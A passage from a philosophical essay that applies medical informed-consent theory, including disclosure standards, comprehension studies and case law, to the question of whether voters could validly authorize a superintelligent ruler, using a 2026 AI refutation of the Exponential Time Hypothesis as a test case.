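A more serious limitation is that the proof shows only that a person could not predict *every* decision. She might still predict most of them. Anyone can predict that a superintelligence will give the right answer to a simple sum, and if a ruler had bound itself to a published tax table, every taxpayer who could read the table could predict what they would owe. Yampolskiy acknowledges that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance, though he expects them to do worst with superintelligent systems in unfamiliar situations.

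Yampolskiy does deny that forecasts are good enough. In a *Nautilus* essay, he and the lawyer Tam Hunt argue that having only "probabilistic confidence" that a system is safe is unacceptable when the stakes are this high. That may be a good reason not to build such a system, but it would be a very strange condition for consent, because what doctors can tell patients is mostly probabilities. The woman with the failing heart valve knew that some patients die during surgery, and no one could tell her whether she would be one of them.

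### Predicting the win without the moves

The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would play, but they knew it would try to win. Yampolskiy uses this example himself, and quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

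Chess players can use the Elo rating system to predict their average results from their ratings alone, without knowing any of the moves. A player rated *d* points above her opponent should score on average 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. If she is 800 points stronger, that comes to about 0.99. The gap in ability that makes the result predictable also prevents her opponent from predicting all her moves. An opponent who could do that would have to be about as good as she is, and then nobody could be confident that she would win.

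Yampolskiy's paper includes several arguments that people could predict broad outcomes without understanding the details. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with very advanced technology could make the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values would know roughly what kind of world to expect. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule some futures out. Even systems whose details are unpredictable can behave predictably on a large scale. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who simplified some computer models of this type and could still predict their broad behaviour. Weather forecasts are similarly made without tracking individual molecules of air. A useful explanation can therefore leave out nearly everything, which weakens Yampolskiy's remark about a trillion parameters.

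Bostrom's reply also shows why not knowing the ruler's goals would be so damaging. The engineers could predict Deep Blue's result because they knew its goal was to win. Someone who did not know whether its goal was to win or to lose as quickly as possible could not have predicted the result, even after years of studying its strength.

### When the result is not enough

A voter might let a superintelligence run the electricity grid if she knew that the lights would stay on and the bills would fall, since few people have views about which power station should start up first. Similarly, an airline passenger wants to get to Lisbon and doesn't mind what altitude the controllers choose, and legislators judge central banks partly by whether inflation is on target.

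Suppose a ruler promises to end drunk driving. It could run free trains all night, fit every car with a lock that tests the driver's breath, ban alcohol, or follow everyone's movements around the clock. All four might produce the same fall in road deaths. A voter told only about the fall in deaths would not know whether she had approved free trains or constant surveillance. Yampolskiy writes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are undesirable and unsafe.

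What happens to citizens in pursuit of a political goal matters in itself, whereas in chess winning has an agreed definition and nobody minds what happens to the pawns. Framing an innocent man would wrong him even if it prevented a riot. Mary Schloendorff's surgeons presumably shared her aim of getting well, but they pursued it by means she had forbidden. The choice of means also determines who bears the burdens, and some means might change people's values so that they approve of a result they would once have rejected.

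Forbidding certain actions is a partial solution. Deep Blue's engineers could not predict its moves, but they could be sure it would never move a bishop straight down the board, because the rules did not allow it. People could similarly know some things a ruler would not do, even if they could not predict what it would do, provided that the limits held.

People can only prohibit what they can describe. The online encyclopedia Arbital, which Yampolskiy quotes, describes strategies that people "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them in advance". A list of banned methods would miss those strategies, so a ban on effects would work better. Most basic rights are already worded that way. For example, a law against killing people covers poisons that nobody has invented. A ban on an effect is much less reliable if the effect is hard to define. Most people would want to forbid a ruler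 from manipulating them, but they would struggle to say where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. A superintelligence might be extremely persuasive without breaking any rule they had written.

The second premise is true in the sense that nobody could comprehend every decision a superintelligence would make. But if consent required that, no patient could agree to an operation, because she can't foresee every cut. People might well be able to learn the ruler's aims, the likely results and the limits on its methods, so the premise is doubtful if it rules this out. Anyone who defends the impossibility argument has to show that this knowledge would be unavailable or not enough for consent.

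### A test from mathematics

Mathematics offers some evidence about whether the work of a very capable AI must be beyond human understanding. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) introduces a problem about logical expressions whose variables can each be true or false. The problem is how long it takes to find out whether some combination of values makes the whole expression true. The obvious method is to try every combination. There are 2^*n* combinations for *n* variables, which is more than a thousand trillion for 50 variables.

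There are cleverer methods, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that all of them take exponential time in the worst case. Specifically, for a standard version of the problem called 3-SAT, the time would grow at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed number *c* greater than zero. For 27 years, computer scientists relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard too. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted it. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time that grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*). Since *n*/√log *n* eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, this time grows more slowly than the hypothesis allowed.

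Both companies also used Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper, which describes its Lean proof as "written by AI models and reviewed by other instances of the same models". A proof like this can establish that a theorem is true before any human has followed the argument.

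Specialists took up the refutation at once. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) discussed it on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, two days after the announcement and again four days later. If specialists had not taken it up, it would have been a good example of an AI result that people could rely on without understanding.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate that the algorithm behind its main theorem tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. OpenAI's paper had not stated this. The number has more than 39,000 digits, so the algorithm will never speed up a calculation on any real computer. Szeider did this without judging whether the proof was correct. For anyone who only wanted to know whether the discovery would affect their software, this was the material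 fact, and they could understand it without reading the proof.

He also compared the formal statement Lean had checked with the result OpenAI intended. They matched, except that the formal version gave a weaker bound, which was still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but someone still has to check that it is the statement people care about. If a superintelligent ruler had a formally verified goal, people would likewise need to check that it was the goal they cared about, and they might be able to do so.

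Szeider's note shows that a human expert could read an AI's algorithm and learn something from it that the paper had left out, though it does not show that people understand the whole proof. This is some evidence against the idea that a machine would lose its advantage if it had to produce reasoning that people can follow. The models' advantage may have lain mostly in finding the proof, and following an argument is often far easier than finding it. In 3-SAT, for example, finding a combination of values that works may take a very long time, but anyone with a pencil can check one that somebody else has found. Much of what looks incomprehensible in an AI's work may therefore be only opaque or badly explained.

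A superintelligent government may be harder to follow. The models that refuted the hypothesis may be far less capable than such a ruler. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a proof has to consist of steps that anyone can check. A decision about pensions might depend on a million uncertain predictions about people's lives, weighed against one another in a way that cannot be summarised briefly. Szeider is a specialist, and most voters could not have made his calculation, so they would need to trust someone who could.

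Speed may be the greater problem. When Aaronson heard about the refutation, he wrote that people were still struggling "to digest the previous courses" of AI mathematics. Mathematicians can wait until next year to read new results, but a government makes binding decisions every day, and an explanation that arrives ten thousand decisions later is of limited use to the people who have to live under them.

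### How much of this is new to medicine

Doctors and patients have long faced most of these kinds of ignorance. A surgeon may not know what she will do until she sees the tumour. Researchers run a clinical trial because they don't know whether the drug works. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a good explanation of how they cause unconsciousness, and patients validly agreed to them because the drugs had a long record of use.

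Medicine has not had to deal with a decision-maker whose reasons no human could follow. A patient who is baffled by her cardiologist's advice can ask another cardiologist whether it makes sense.

| Kind of ignorance | Who is ignorant | Would more explanation help? | Has medicine met it before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The public, and sometimes the makers too | Yes, if someone can get at the reasoning | Yes: Martin Salgo's doctors did not tell him the dangers |
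| Incomprehensibility | Every human being | Only by simplifying, with some loss | Only in part: patients are often baffled, but other doctors are not |
| Unpredictability of particular choices | Everyone except perhaps the ruler | Not about each choice, but people can learn the aims, the odds and the limits | Yes: surgeons make decisions during an operation |
| Choices the ruler cannot yet foresee | Everyone, including the ruler | No, except about how the ruler will decide | Yes: clinical trials, and research on stored tissue |
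| The ruler's goals or character | The public, and perhaps the makers | Somewhat, though evidence of behaviour would help more | Only in part: patients must judge a doctor's motives, but doctors are human |

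## How much a person must understand for consent to be valid

The argument that no vote could put a superintelligence in charge starts from the premise that people can validly authorize only what they understand. If that premise is true, much medical research may lack valid consent. Over the last few decades, researchers have tested what people understand when they agree to join a study, and have found that their understanding is poor.

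In a survey that Joffe and colleagues published in 2001, 29% of American cancer patients in clinical trials wrongly believed that the trial treatment had already been proved the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Nearly two-thirds did not recognize that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. The philosophers Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich begin *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021) with these figures and ask whether the patients' consent was valid. If it was not, doctors were experimenting on people without permission and someone should have stopped them, but hardly anyone has reacted that way.

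*Can informed consent to research be adapted to risk?* (Bromwich and Rid, 2014) describes interviews with 263 research participants, of whom 63 reported no risk of any kind and 37 mentioned only the risks of standard treatment. It also cites a literature review which found that in 14 of 23 studies, no more than half the participants could recognize or name a trial's risks and side effects. In most studies, though, the majority adequately understood the trial's purpose, how it worked and that they could leave. Some of these tests may measure memory more than understanding.

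Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt (2019) found that experts do not always insist on the understanding they say valid consent requires. In their study of consent to biobanks, which store tissue for future research, a panel of specialists from several disciplines agreed on a list of facts that people had to understand for their consent to be valid. The researchers then showed the panel that a third of potential participants had not understood every fact, even after going over the list again and retaking the test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the specialists were unwilling to exclude people who had not understood them. According to Bioethics Today's *Informed Consent: A Matter of Aspiration Since 1966 (At Least)*, Beskow and Weinfurt suggest that understanding may be "an ethical aspiration" rather than a requirement.

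Either the panel had set the standard too high or some of its members did not fully believe in it. They may also have considered the stakes, since misunderstanding a biobank is unlikely to do anyone much harm. The same specialists might have been much stricter about a confused patient facing brain surgery or a confused electorate.

### Whatever must be disclosed must be understood

On what Millum and Bromwich call the "standard view", the disclosure and comprehension requirements have the same content, so consent is invalid if the researcher leaves out something she should have disclosed or if the participant fails to understand it. Most official guidelines broadly follow this view. One international set requires researchers to explain 26 items, plus nine more in particular contexts, and to ensure that people have understood. The standard is lower than it sounds, because for risks it might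 be enough to know roughly how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are.

Faden and Beauchamp gave this view its most influential defence in a 1986 book. They think of informed consent as autonomous authorization, an act by which a person governs her own life. She can't do that if she doesn't know facts that would have changed her mind, so she must understand everything she would consider relevant to the decision. They think disclosure matters because it usually produces this understanding. A cardiologist who needs heart surgery may already understand what she needs to, so her consent can be valid even if her surgeon explains nothing.

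The main weakness of this theory is that nobody knows all the relevant facts. An experimental drug may have undiscovered dangers that a patient would certainly consider relevant, but most people think she can consent to take it. Faden and Beauchamp's supporters could require her to understand only what the researcher knows. Millum and Bromwich object that this abandons the original reason for requiring comprehension, because the researcher may know much less than the patient needs to know to make a choice that fits her values.

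Superintelligent rule makes the problem worse. If voters had to understand every fact they would consider relevant, they would need to know in advance, for example, that the ruler would close their local hospital twelve years after taking power. Nobody could meet that standard, even for an ordinary election. A more reasonable standard would require voters to understand the main risks and benefits and the alternatives, but not to follow the ruler's reasoning. It is uncertain whether anyone could explain even those to them.

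### A fair chance to understand

In *The Lancet* in 2003, the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argued against the standard view that valid consent to research requires comprehension. In the abstract of a later version, *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (Sreenivasan 2007), he accuses the view's defenders of confusing an aspiration with a minimum standard. He also thinks they make researchers wholly responsible for comprehension, when participants should bear some of the responsibility, and that their view would require shutting down many perfectly ethical studies. Because insisting on comprehension has such serious drawbacks, he argues, the justification for it "had better be pretty impressive".

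The justification Sreenivasan considers for requiring comprehension is that it lets people protect their own interests, but sometimes those interests are already safe. Suppose a trial has passed ethical review, is beyond the earliest phase of testing, and offers each participant benefits that outweigh her risks, not counting any benefit to science. Sreenivasan thinks a competent adult who joins freely after hearing the relevant information gives valid consent, even if she misunderstands the balance of risks and benefits. She must know what consenting means and roughly what will happen to her, such as a course of injections, but for the rest it is enough that she had a fair opportunity to learn it.

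Sreenivasan's argument looks promising if the ruler means well. If independent judges could confirm that nearly everyone would be better off under a superintelligence, perhaps it would not matter that voters had misunderstood the details.

Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that no trial both fits Sreenivasan's description and raises the problem he wanted to solve. Even a trial that compares two ordinary treatments usually requires extra blood tests, scans or biopsies to collect data, which add risks for the participant but do nothing for her health. A few studies avoid these extras, but their participants correctly believe that their treatment is meant to benefit them, so they have no misconception to excuse. Bromwich also rejects Sreenivasan's suggestion that an ignorant "yes" should count as much as an ignorant "no", because going ahead without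 valid consent violates a right, whereas holding back after an ignorant refusal does not.

Her point about biopsies applies strongly to politics. Governments burden some people for the sake of others, through taxes, quarantines and compulsory purchase of land, and a benevolent superintelligence would presumably do the same. It might benefit the country enormously and still leave a particular farmer worse off. Sreenivasan's argument would not cover that farmer's consent, because it requires a favourable balance for each person who consents.

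The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a patient who could understand a simple explanation if she tried but doesn't bother. It is hard to blame her doctor for that, and a voter who ignores a clear leaflet about a superintelligence is in the same position. But if the ruler's reasoning is incomprehensible, and not merely opaque, no leaflet gives anyone an opportunity to understand it. Sreenivasan's appeal to a fair opportunity can therefore account for people who don't try to understand, but it is much less help when understanding is impossible.

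Even a real opportunity to learn may not be enough. Jansen (2022), in *Two Models of Informed Consent*, imagines someone who is willing to join a trial and has had every chance to learn about it, but does not want to. Jansen suggests that a researcher who knows she is uninformed should not enrol her. That is difficult to explain if consent requires only a fair opportunity to learn. Anyone who organized a vote on superintelligent rule would probably know that millions of voters were in her position.

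### Fairness to both sides

In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer also give up the general requirement of substantial comprehension. They argue that consent is valid if researchers treat participants fairly as they decide. Researchers are owed fairness too, so they have a claim to know in advance what counts as valid consent and to have reasonable limits on their responsibility for other people's understanding.

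PRIM&R's *From the Director: Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, a research-ethics association's tribute to Wertheimer, summarizes two examples from Miller and Wertheimer. In the first, researchers randomly assign depressed patients to one of two standard treatments with similar risks and benefits. The researchers explain this clearly, but some patients still think a doctor will choose the better treatment for them. Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful to turn these patients away, since they chose freely and the misunderstanding is unlikely to hurt them. In the second example, patients receive either an experimental antidepressant or a placebo. A patient with the same false belief does not realize that she may get no active treatment, and Miller and Wertheimer think her consent is invalid.

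The director of PRIM&R objects that people should know they are taking part in research even if the risk is tiny. Research aims at general knowledge and follows a fixed protocol, so someone who thinks she is receiving personal care has misunderstood what she has joined. A voter who thought a superintelligent ruler would only advise parliament would have made a similar mistake, which would be serious even if the advice was excellent.

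In Miller and Wertheimer's theory, fairness requires more effort to promote and test comprehension when the stakes are higher. The stakes of consenting to rule by a superintelligence are so high that its makers could hardly object to the trouble of testing voters. A voter who did not realize that she was giving up the power to remove the ruler would be like the patient who didn't know about the placebo. The theory is less clear about a voter who understands everything that anyone can explain to her. Miller and Wertheimer were mainly concerned with researchers who know what their participants have missed. If neither the makers nor the voters can tell what the ruler will do, neither side has cheated the other, but the voters are still taking an enormous risk that they cannot judge.

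Miller and Wertheimer also doubt that validity is always the right question. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) discusses an example in which a man asks to borrow a woman's lawn blower. She thinks he said "lawn mower" and says yes. She would never have lent him the blower, but he does nothing wrong by taking it. Miller and Wertheimer think this is what matters, whether or not we say that she consented. Millum and Bromwich reply that validity still makes a difference, because if he had asked to keep the blower, her mistake would give her a reason to ask for it back.

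The same could happen after a referendum. Officials who honestly believed that the voters had understood the proposal might be blameless for putting the machine in charge. But if most voters had badly misunderstood it, they would have a strong case for getting their government back, and it would matter a great deal whether the arrangement allowed that.

### Knowing what one permits

Millum and Bromwich's own theory requires even less comprehension. They think a person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to, but need not understand the risks, the purpose or the alternatives. On their view, concealing a known risk can still make consent invalid because the person who conceals it controls the decision illegitimately.

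Their reason is that consent is an act of communication, so it requires only the understanding needed to perform that act. A patient who says yes because he thinks his doctor is asking about traffic, when she is asking to take his blood, has not consented to anything. But someone who lends you her car for an hour without knowing why you want it has still consented to the loan.

It would be fairly easy to teach voters that they were giving consent and how to refuse, but without teaching, some might think that the referendum was advisory or that a blank ballot counted as a vote against. It is much harder to decide what it means to know what one is consenting to, because any act can be described in many ways. A doctor who draws blood is "doing something to someone's body" and is also moving the tip of a steel cylinder in a certain direction at a certain speed. The first description is so vague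 that it would also fit removing a kidney, and the second contains details that no patient needs.

Millum and Bromwich choose between descriptions by considering what consent does. Consent changes the rights and duties between people, so a person must understand how those rights and duties will change. A patient who agrees to a blood draw permits his doctor to put a needle into his arm and remove a small amount of blood. The doctor may not put the needle into his foot or hug him, and nobody else gains permission to do anything. If he thinks she is an amateur artist who wants to draw a picture of his blood, he has not given her permission to use a needle.

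People can consent to experiences they have never had. Someone who has never had sex can validly agree to it because he understands how his partner will touch him, even if he doesn't know what it will feel like. Voters could likewise authorize a superintelligent ruler without knowing what it would be like to live under one.

People may also use the same word more or less broadly. In another of Millum and Bromwich's cases, a doctor asks Vincent whether she may insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He agrees, imagining an ordinary hypodermic. The biopsy needle is so much thicker that he would have refused if he had seen it. If he understood "needle" to mean any medical needle, he has consented to the thick one. If he understood it to mean a hypodermic and the doctor meant any medical needle, he has consented only to a hypodermic. If he understood it to mean a hypodermic and she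 meant only the thick needle, they have failed to communicate and he has consented to neither.

### "It may decide anything it judges best"

Suppose people are voting on whether the superintelligence "may decide anything it judges best". Any voter can read that sentence and explain it to a friend, but she may still not understand what she is permitting.

Consenting to a blood draw changes one of the patient's rights against one doctor for a few minutes. Approving the ballot measure would give the superintelligence the power to keep changing everyone's rights and duties. Before the vote, it has no right to tax a voter or take her house, and she has no duty to obey it. Afterwards, it could raise her taxes or order her to move. When she votes, she can't know what rights she will have, because that depends on decisions the superintelligence has not yet made.

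One could argue that she understands this perfectly well. Someone who signs a blank cheque understands what it is without knowing what amount the other person will write on it. Vincent's case supports the argument, because he could permit the thick needle without having a concept of that type of needle. By the same reasoning, a voter who understood that the ruler could decide anything might authorize policies she had never imagined.

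However, people rarely mean "anything" literally. A host who tells her guests to help themselves to anything usually means the food and drink. Millum and Bromwich rely on the philosopher Paul Grice, who explained how shared assumptions let speakers communicate something different from the literal meaning of their words. People share many assumptions about human governments, so if a politician promises to do "whatever it takes" to fix the railways, nobody thinks he is asking for permission to kill people. But people have no such experience of rule by a superintelligence, and many voters would probably take "anything" to mean decisions about things like taxes, roads and hospitals. If the makers meant the sentence literally, those voters would have authorized only the ordinary kinds of decision, just as Vincent might have consented only to a hypodermic.

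One way to find out what a voter meant is to ask her about difficult cases. May the ruler ban her religion if it judges that best? May it decide which couples can have children? May it cancel all future elections, including any vote to remove it? If she sincerely says yes to all of these, she has understood the sentence, but if she says no to any of them, she has agreed to something narrower. A ruler that then relied on the literal wording would be like a nurse who takes two pints of blood and justifies it by saying the patient agreed to a blood draw. Most people would probably object to at least one of these powers.

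The word "best" does little to limit the ruler's power. If a patient lets a surgeon remove any diseased tissue, a pathologist can check afterwards whether the surgeon removed only diseased tissue. But a ruler that may do whatever it *judges* best stays within its limit as long as it is sincere. Since we assume it means well, it would nearly always be sincere, and the voter could never show that it had gone too far.

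Millum and Bromwich write about particular acts and do not settle whether someone can give such a general permission. But they require the person consenting to understand "exactly how these normative boundaries are being redrawn". A strict reader could conclude that a voter who lets the ruler redraw the boundaries at will does not know how they are being redrawn. A more generous reader could accept her consent if she had understood and accepted the extreme cases. On either reading, the wording of the permission is much easier to understand than what it allows.

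A more specific proposal would be easier to authorize. For example, it might allow the ruler to set income tax up to 40%, run the health service and settle commercial disputes, and leave everything else to existing institutions. Voters could then see which of their rights would change, even if they could not follow the reasoning behind any tax decision. If Millum and Bromwich are right, the premise that people must comprehend whatever they authorize is true of what the ruler may do to them, but not of how the ruler thinks.

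### Helping people to decide well

Many people will think this theory requires too little. Millum and Bromwich describe Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer and joins an early trial of an experimental vaccine. His oncologist carefully explains the risks and answers his questions. A week later, she asks whether the risks worry him. "I'm sure this is safe—you're a doctor, after all!" he replies. On their theory, his consent was valid because he knew what he was letting her do to him.

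Millum and Bromwich accept that enrolling someone in research can be wrong even if their consent is valid. In a more extreme case, Billy agrees to join a trial in which surgeons will implant a device in his brain to treat epilepsy. He stares out of the window while the doctor talks, skims the form and asks nothing. He knows that surgeons will open his skull, so he may understand enough for his consent to be valid. Millum and Bromwich think enrolling him may still be wrong, because doctors and researchers have a separate duty to help people make good decisions by their own standards. This duty grows stronger as the stakes rise. A clear explanation may be enough for a low-risk biobank, but before brain surgery the doctor should probably test whether Billy has understood the risks.

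The Belmont Report holds that the duty to check research subjects' comprehension grows with the seriousness of the risks. A similar duty would be strongest when people were handing over a government. Organizers could not fulfil this duty just by publishing an accurate description of the proposal. If many voters misunderstood the likely consequences, the organizers would have to explain them again and perhaps postpone the vote.

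Millum and Bromwich base the duty on the professional obligations of doctors and researchers to their patients and participants. An AI company or a campaign group may not have similar obligations to voters, although a government that organized the referendum might. Breaching the duty also doesn't invalidate consent. If the organizers rushed millions of people like Billy through the polling stations, they would have behaved badly, but the machine could still have acquired the right to rule. Faulting the organizers seems a weak response to a mistake that might be permanent.

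### When nobody can explain the risks

In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Tom Dougherty disagrees with Millum and Bromwich on both points. He is less certain than they are that people must know what they are permitting, and he thinks people must also know the main risks. He tests the first idea with a case that resembles the blank cheque. Taylor asks to surprise Cameron with something unannounced, and Cameron agrees. Cameron seems to have consented without knowing what Taylor will do.

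Perhaps Cameron has a rough idea of what people do as surprises and has consented to any of those things. That would explain why Cameron could complain if the surprise turned out to be a punch. But suppose Taylor gently strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm, making Cameron's fingers curl, which Cameron had no idea was possible. Some people will think the consent covers this, while others will think nobody can consent to an act she could not conceive of. Dougherty leans towards the second view but considers the dispute finely balanced.

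If he is right to lean that way, a superintelligence would often exceed its authority. One of the main reasons for wanting such a ruler is that it might find solutions nobody had imagined, and voters could not have conceived of those solutions when they approved "anything it judges best". To authorize a decision, they would have to be able to conceive of it, but they would not have to predict it. In another of Dougherty's cases, a patient wrongly insists that a tube is for photographing his stomach but says he would be happy with a biopsy too. He has consented to the biopsy because he can conceive of it, even though he does not expect it. A voter could similarly authorize a tax that she thought would never be imposed.

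Dougherty's argument about risk begins with a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. A medic can pull the refugee out, with a 50% risk of causing paralysis. The medic can also wait for engineers who could do it safely, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse first and kill the refugee. A third option is to prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot. The medic and the refugee share no language, but the medic manages to convey the idea of pulling the refugee out, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

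The medic has done everything possible to explain, and the refugee knows what the gesture permits. Dougherty still thinks the consent is invalid, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. He concludes that consent is valid only if the person is in a good enough position to choose, so it can be invalid even when nobody is to blame. She must at least know the major risks, the major benefits and the alternatives. She can accept not knowing lesser details, and sometimes it is enough to know roughly how likely and how bad the outcomes are.

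Millum and Bromwich could reply that the refugee did consent, but made a badly informed decision. The case does not refute them, because on either theory the medic should take care over the refugee's interests. But Dougherty's verdict seems more plausible, because a thumbs-up from someone who has never heard about the paralysis is a poor justification for causing it.

On Dougherty's theory, voters would not have to follow a superintelligence's reasoning, but they would need a rough idea of how badly its rule could go and what else they could choose. The medic has figures for every option and lacks only a way to communicate them, but there may be no reliable figures for rule by a superintelligence. If so, the makers could clearly explain everything they knew, and the voters might still be too poorly informed to consent. Dougherty admits that he has not worked out exactly how well informed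 people must be. He thinks the threshold should protect people without preventing too many valuable dealings, so supporters of the superintelligence could argue for a lower one if its benefits were large enough.

They might also use the refugee's case in their favour. Dougherty thinks the medic must act in the refugee's best interests when valid consent is impossible and doing nothing would be harmful. If voters can't validly consent to a superintelligence, perhaps it should likewise govern in their best interests. But the medic can act without consent only because the shelter may collapse at any moment, and the permission covers only the rescue. Most countries already have a government that can carry on while people learn more.

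## What the ruler or its makers would have to disclose

Someone has to tell people most of what they must understand before they authorize a ruler. The leading American case on what doctors must tell patients began in December 1958, when nineteen-year-old Jerry Canterbury developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. A neurosurgeon, William Spence, suspected a ruptured disc and told him he needed an operation on his spine. Canterbury didn't ask what it involved. His mother asked Spence over the telephone whether the operation was serious, and he replied "not anymore than any other operation".

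The day after the surgery Canterbury fell out of his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Nobody could say for certain whether the surgery, the fall or his original condition had paralysed him, but Spence testified that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis even without a fall. He had not told Canterbury about this risk, partly because he thought that doing so might put patients off surgery they needed.

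*Canterbury v. Spence* (Robinson, 1972) held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding whether to have the treatment. Most American courts that had considered the question required doctors to disclose whatever other doctors in the area customarily disclosed. Robinson rejected that standard because he doubted that such customs really existed, feared that a mere habit of silence would be mistaken for a custom, and thought the standard let doctors make a decision that belonged to the patient.

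Robinson considered going further and requiring doctors to disclose whatever the particular patient would find significant, which Pope (2011) calls the "subjective standard" in *Health Law I*. Robinson thought this would be best for patients but unfair to doctors, who would have to guess what each patient cared about. Chwang reports in *A Puzzle about Consent in Research and in Practice* that about half of American states had adopted some patient-centred standard by 2010.

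British law has moved towards requiring doctors to disclose what the particular patient would want to know. In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her that diabetic mothers had a 9–10% chance of the baby's shoulders sticking during birth. McLellan thought serious harm to the baby was very unlikely, and that any diabetic mother who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in mothers' interests. The baby's shoulder stuck, McLellan took twelve minutes to free him, and the lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

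Kerr and Reed (2015), in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, held that Montgomery's doctor, McLellan, should have warned her. They kept the requirement to disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would care about, and added those that the doctor knows, or ought to know, this particular patient would care about. They mention an Australian woman, already blind in one eye, whose surgeon had not warned her of a risk of blindness in the other.

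### Applying the standards to a ruler

Professional custom offers no guidance on what to disclose, because nobody has ever sought consent to rule by a superintelligence. AI companies could develop a custom, but they would presumably want people to say yes, so Robinson's worry about habits of silence would apply to them too.

As Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* explains, the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that accepted medical practice determines which alternatives are reasonable enough for a doctor to discuss with a patient. A similar rule would be dangerous in a vote on a superintelligent ruler, because no profession has the expertise to exclude any of the alternatives, and the makers would have a motive to do so. Those alternatives might include a machine that only gives advice, a machine with power over a single domain, or waiting ten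 years.

The hypothetical reasonable patient is a workable standard because nearly everyone wants to stay alive and avoid disability. Reasonable voters have less in common. They would all want to know the chance of a catastrophe and whether they could reverse the decision, but a monk might also need to know what the ruler would do about monasteries, and a farmer what it would do about land. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2017) suggests judging a risk by its likelihood and severity together, so that doctors can usually leave out remote, minor risks. That is a sensible way to shorten the list, but voters may still disagree about how severe a particular loss would be, such as the loss of a monastery.

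Chwang distinguishes material facts from facts a patient would merely like to know. Someone who will die unless surgeons amputate her leg wants to know whether it will hurt, though she will agree either way. Her doctor ought to tell her, but on Chwang's view her consent is valid even if the doctor doesn't. Likewise, many voters would want to know whether the ruler was conscious, but they could validly consent without being told if the answer would not change how they voted.

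A superintelligence might be able to meet the subjective standard better than any doctor. It could talk to every voter separately, find out what she cared about and tell her the relevant facts, which would largely answer Robinson's objection that the standard demands too much guesswork. This would also help people who don't know what to ask. McLellan said she would have explained the danger if Montgomery had asked about "exact risks", but a patient can't ask about a risk she has never heard of.

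A machine that tailors its disclosures to what matters to each voter could use the same information to persuade her. Two neighbours might hear quite different but true accounts of the same proposal. It would be safer to publish one account for everybody, let people ask the machine further questions, and publish all the answers so that journalists and opponents could compare them.

### Two participants who understand the same things

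Suppose a researcher asks a man to join a trial of a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. She knows only about A and B. Nobody has discovered C or D yet, so she has not been careless. She tells him about A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks. He understands this and agrees to take the drug.

Now suppose the researcher also knows about C, though still not about D. She again tells him about A and B, adds that there may be unknown risks, and says nothing about C. He understands everything she tells him and agrees.

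Millum and Bromwich think the man's consent is valid if the researcher has never heard of C, but invalid if she knows about it and keeps quiet. Most people would probably agree. Yet he understands the same things in both cases and is equally badly placed to protect himself, so his understanding cannot explain the difference. Millum and Bromwich explain it by what the researcher does. When she hides C, she chooses which facts to let him consider, and so takes partial control of his decision.

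They conclude that the person asking for consent must disclose a fact if and only if:

1. she knows it;
2. she has reason to think it is relevant to the other person's decision; and
3. she judges that he would reasonably expect her to tell him.

Silence about a risk can mislead people who expect to be told about it. Up to a third of people who have a lumbar puncture get a headache from it. Patients expect doctors to mention common side effects, so a doctor who leaves out the headache implies that there is no risk of one.

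Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, call this kind of wrong "fraudulent disclosure", but it does not require a bad motive. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to see how quickly weakened bodies would reject them. The physician who obtained most of the consents described the injection as a skin test for immunity. The researchers avoided the word "cancer" because they believed the cells were harmless and the word would frighten people unnecessarily. Bromwich and Millum argue that this concern was evidence that the patients would have found it relevant that the cells were cancerous.

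A researcher who doesn't know about a widely reported danger has failed in her professional duties. On this account, the participant's consent may still be valid, because her ignorance gives her no control over him. But she takes control of him if she deliberately avoids finding out. Similarly, an AI company that suspected its system would behave badly in an emergency, and cancelled the test that would have shown it, could not honestly list that behaviour among the "unknown risks".

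### A risk that the ruler knows about but cannot explain

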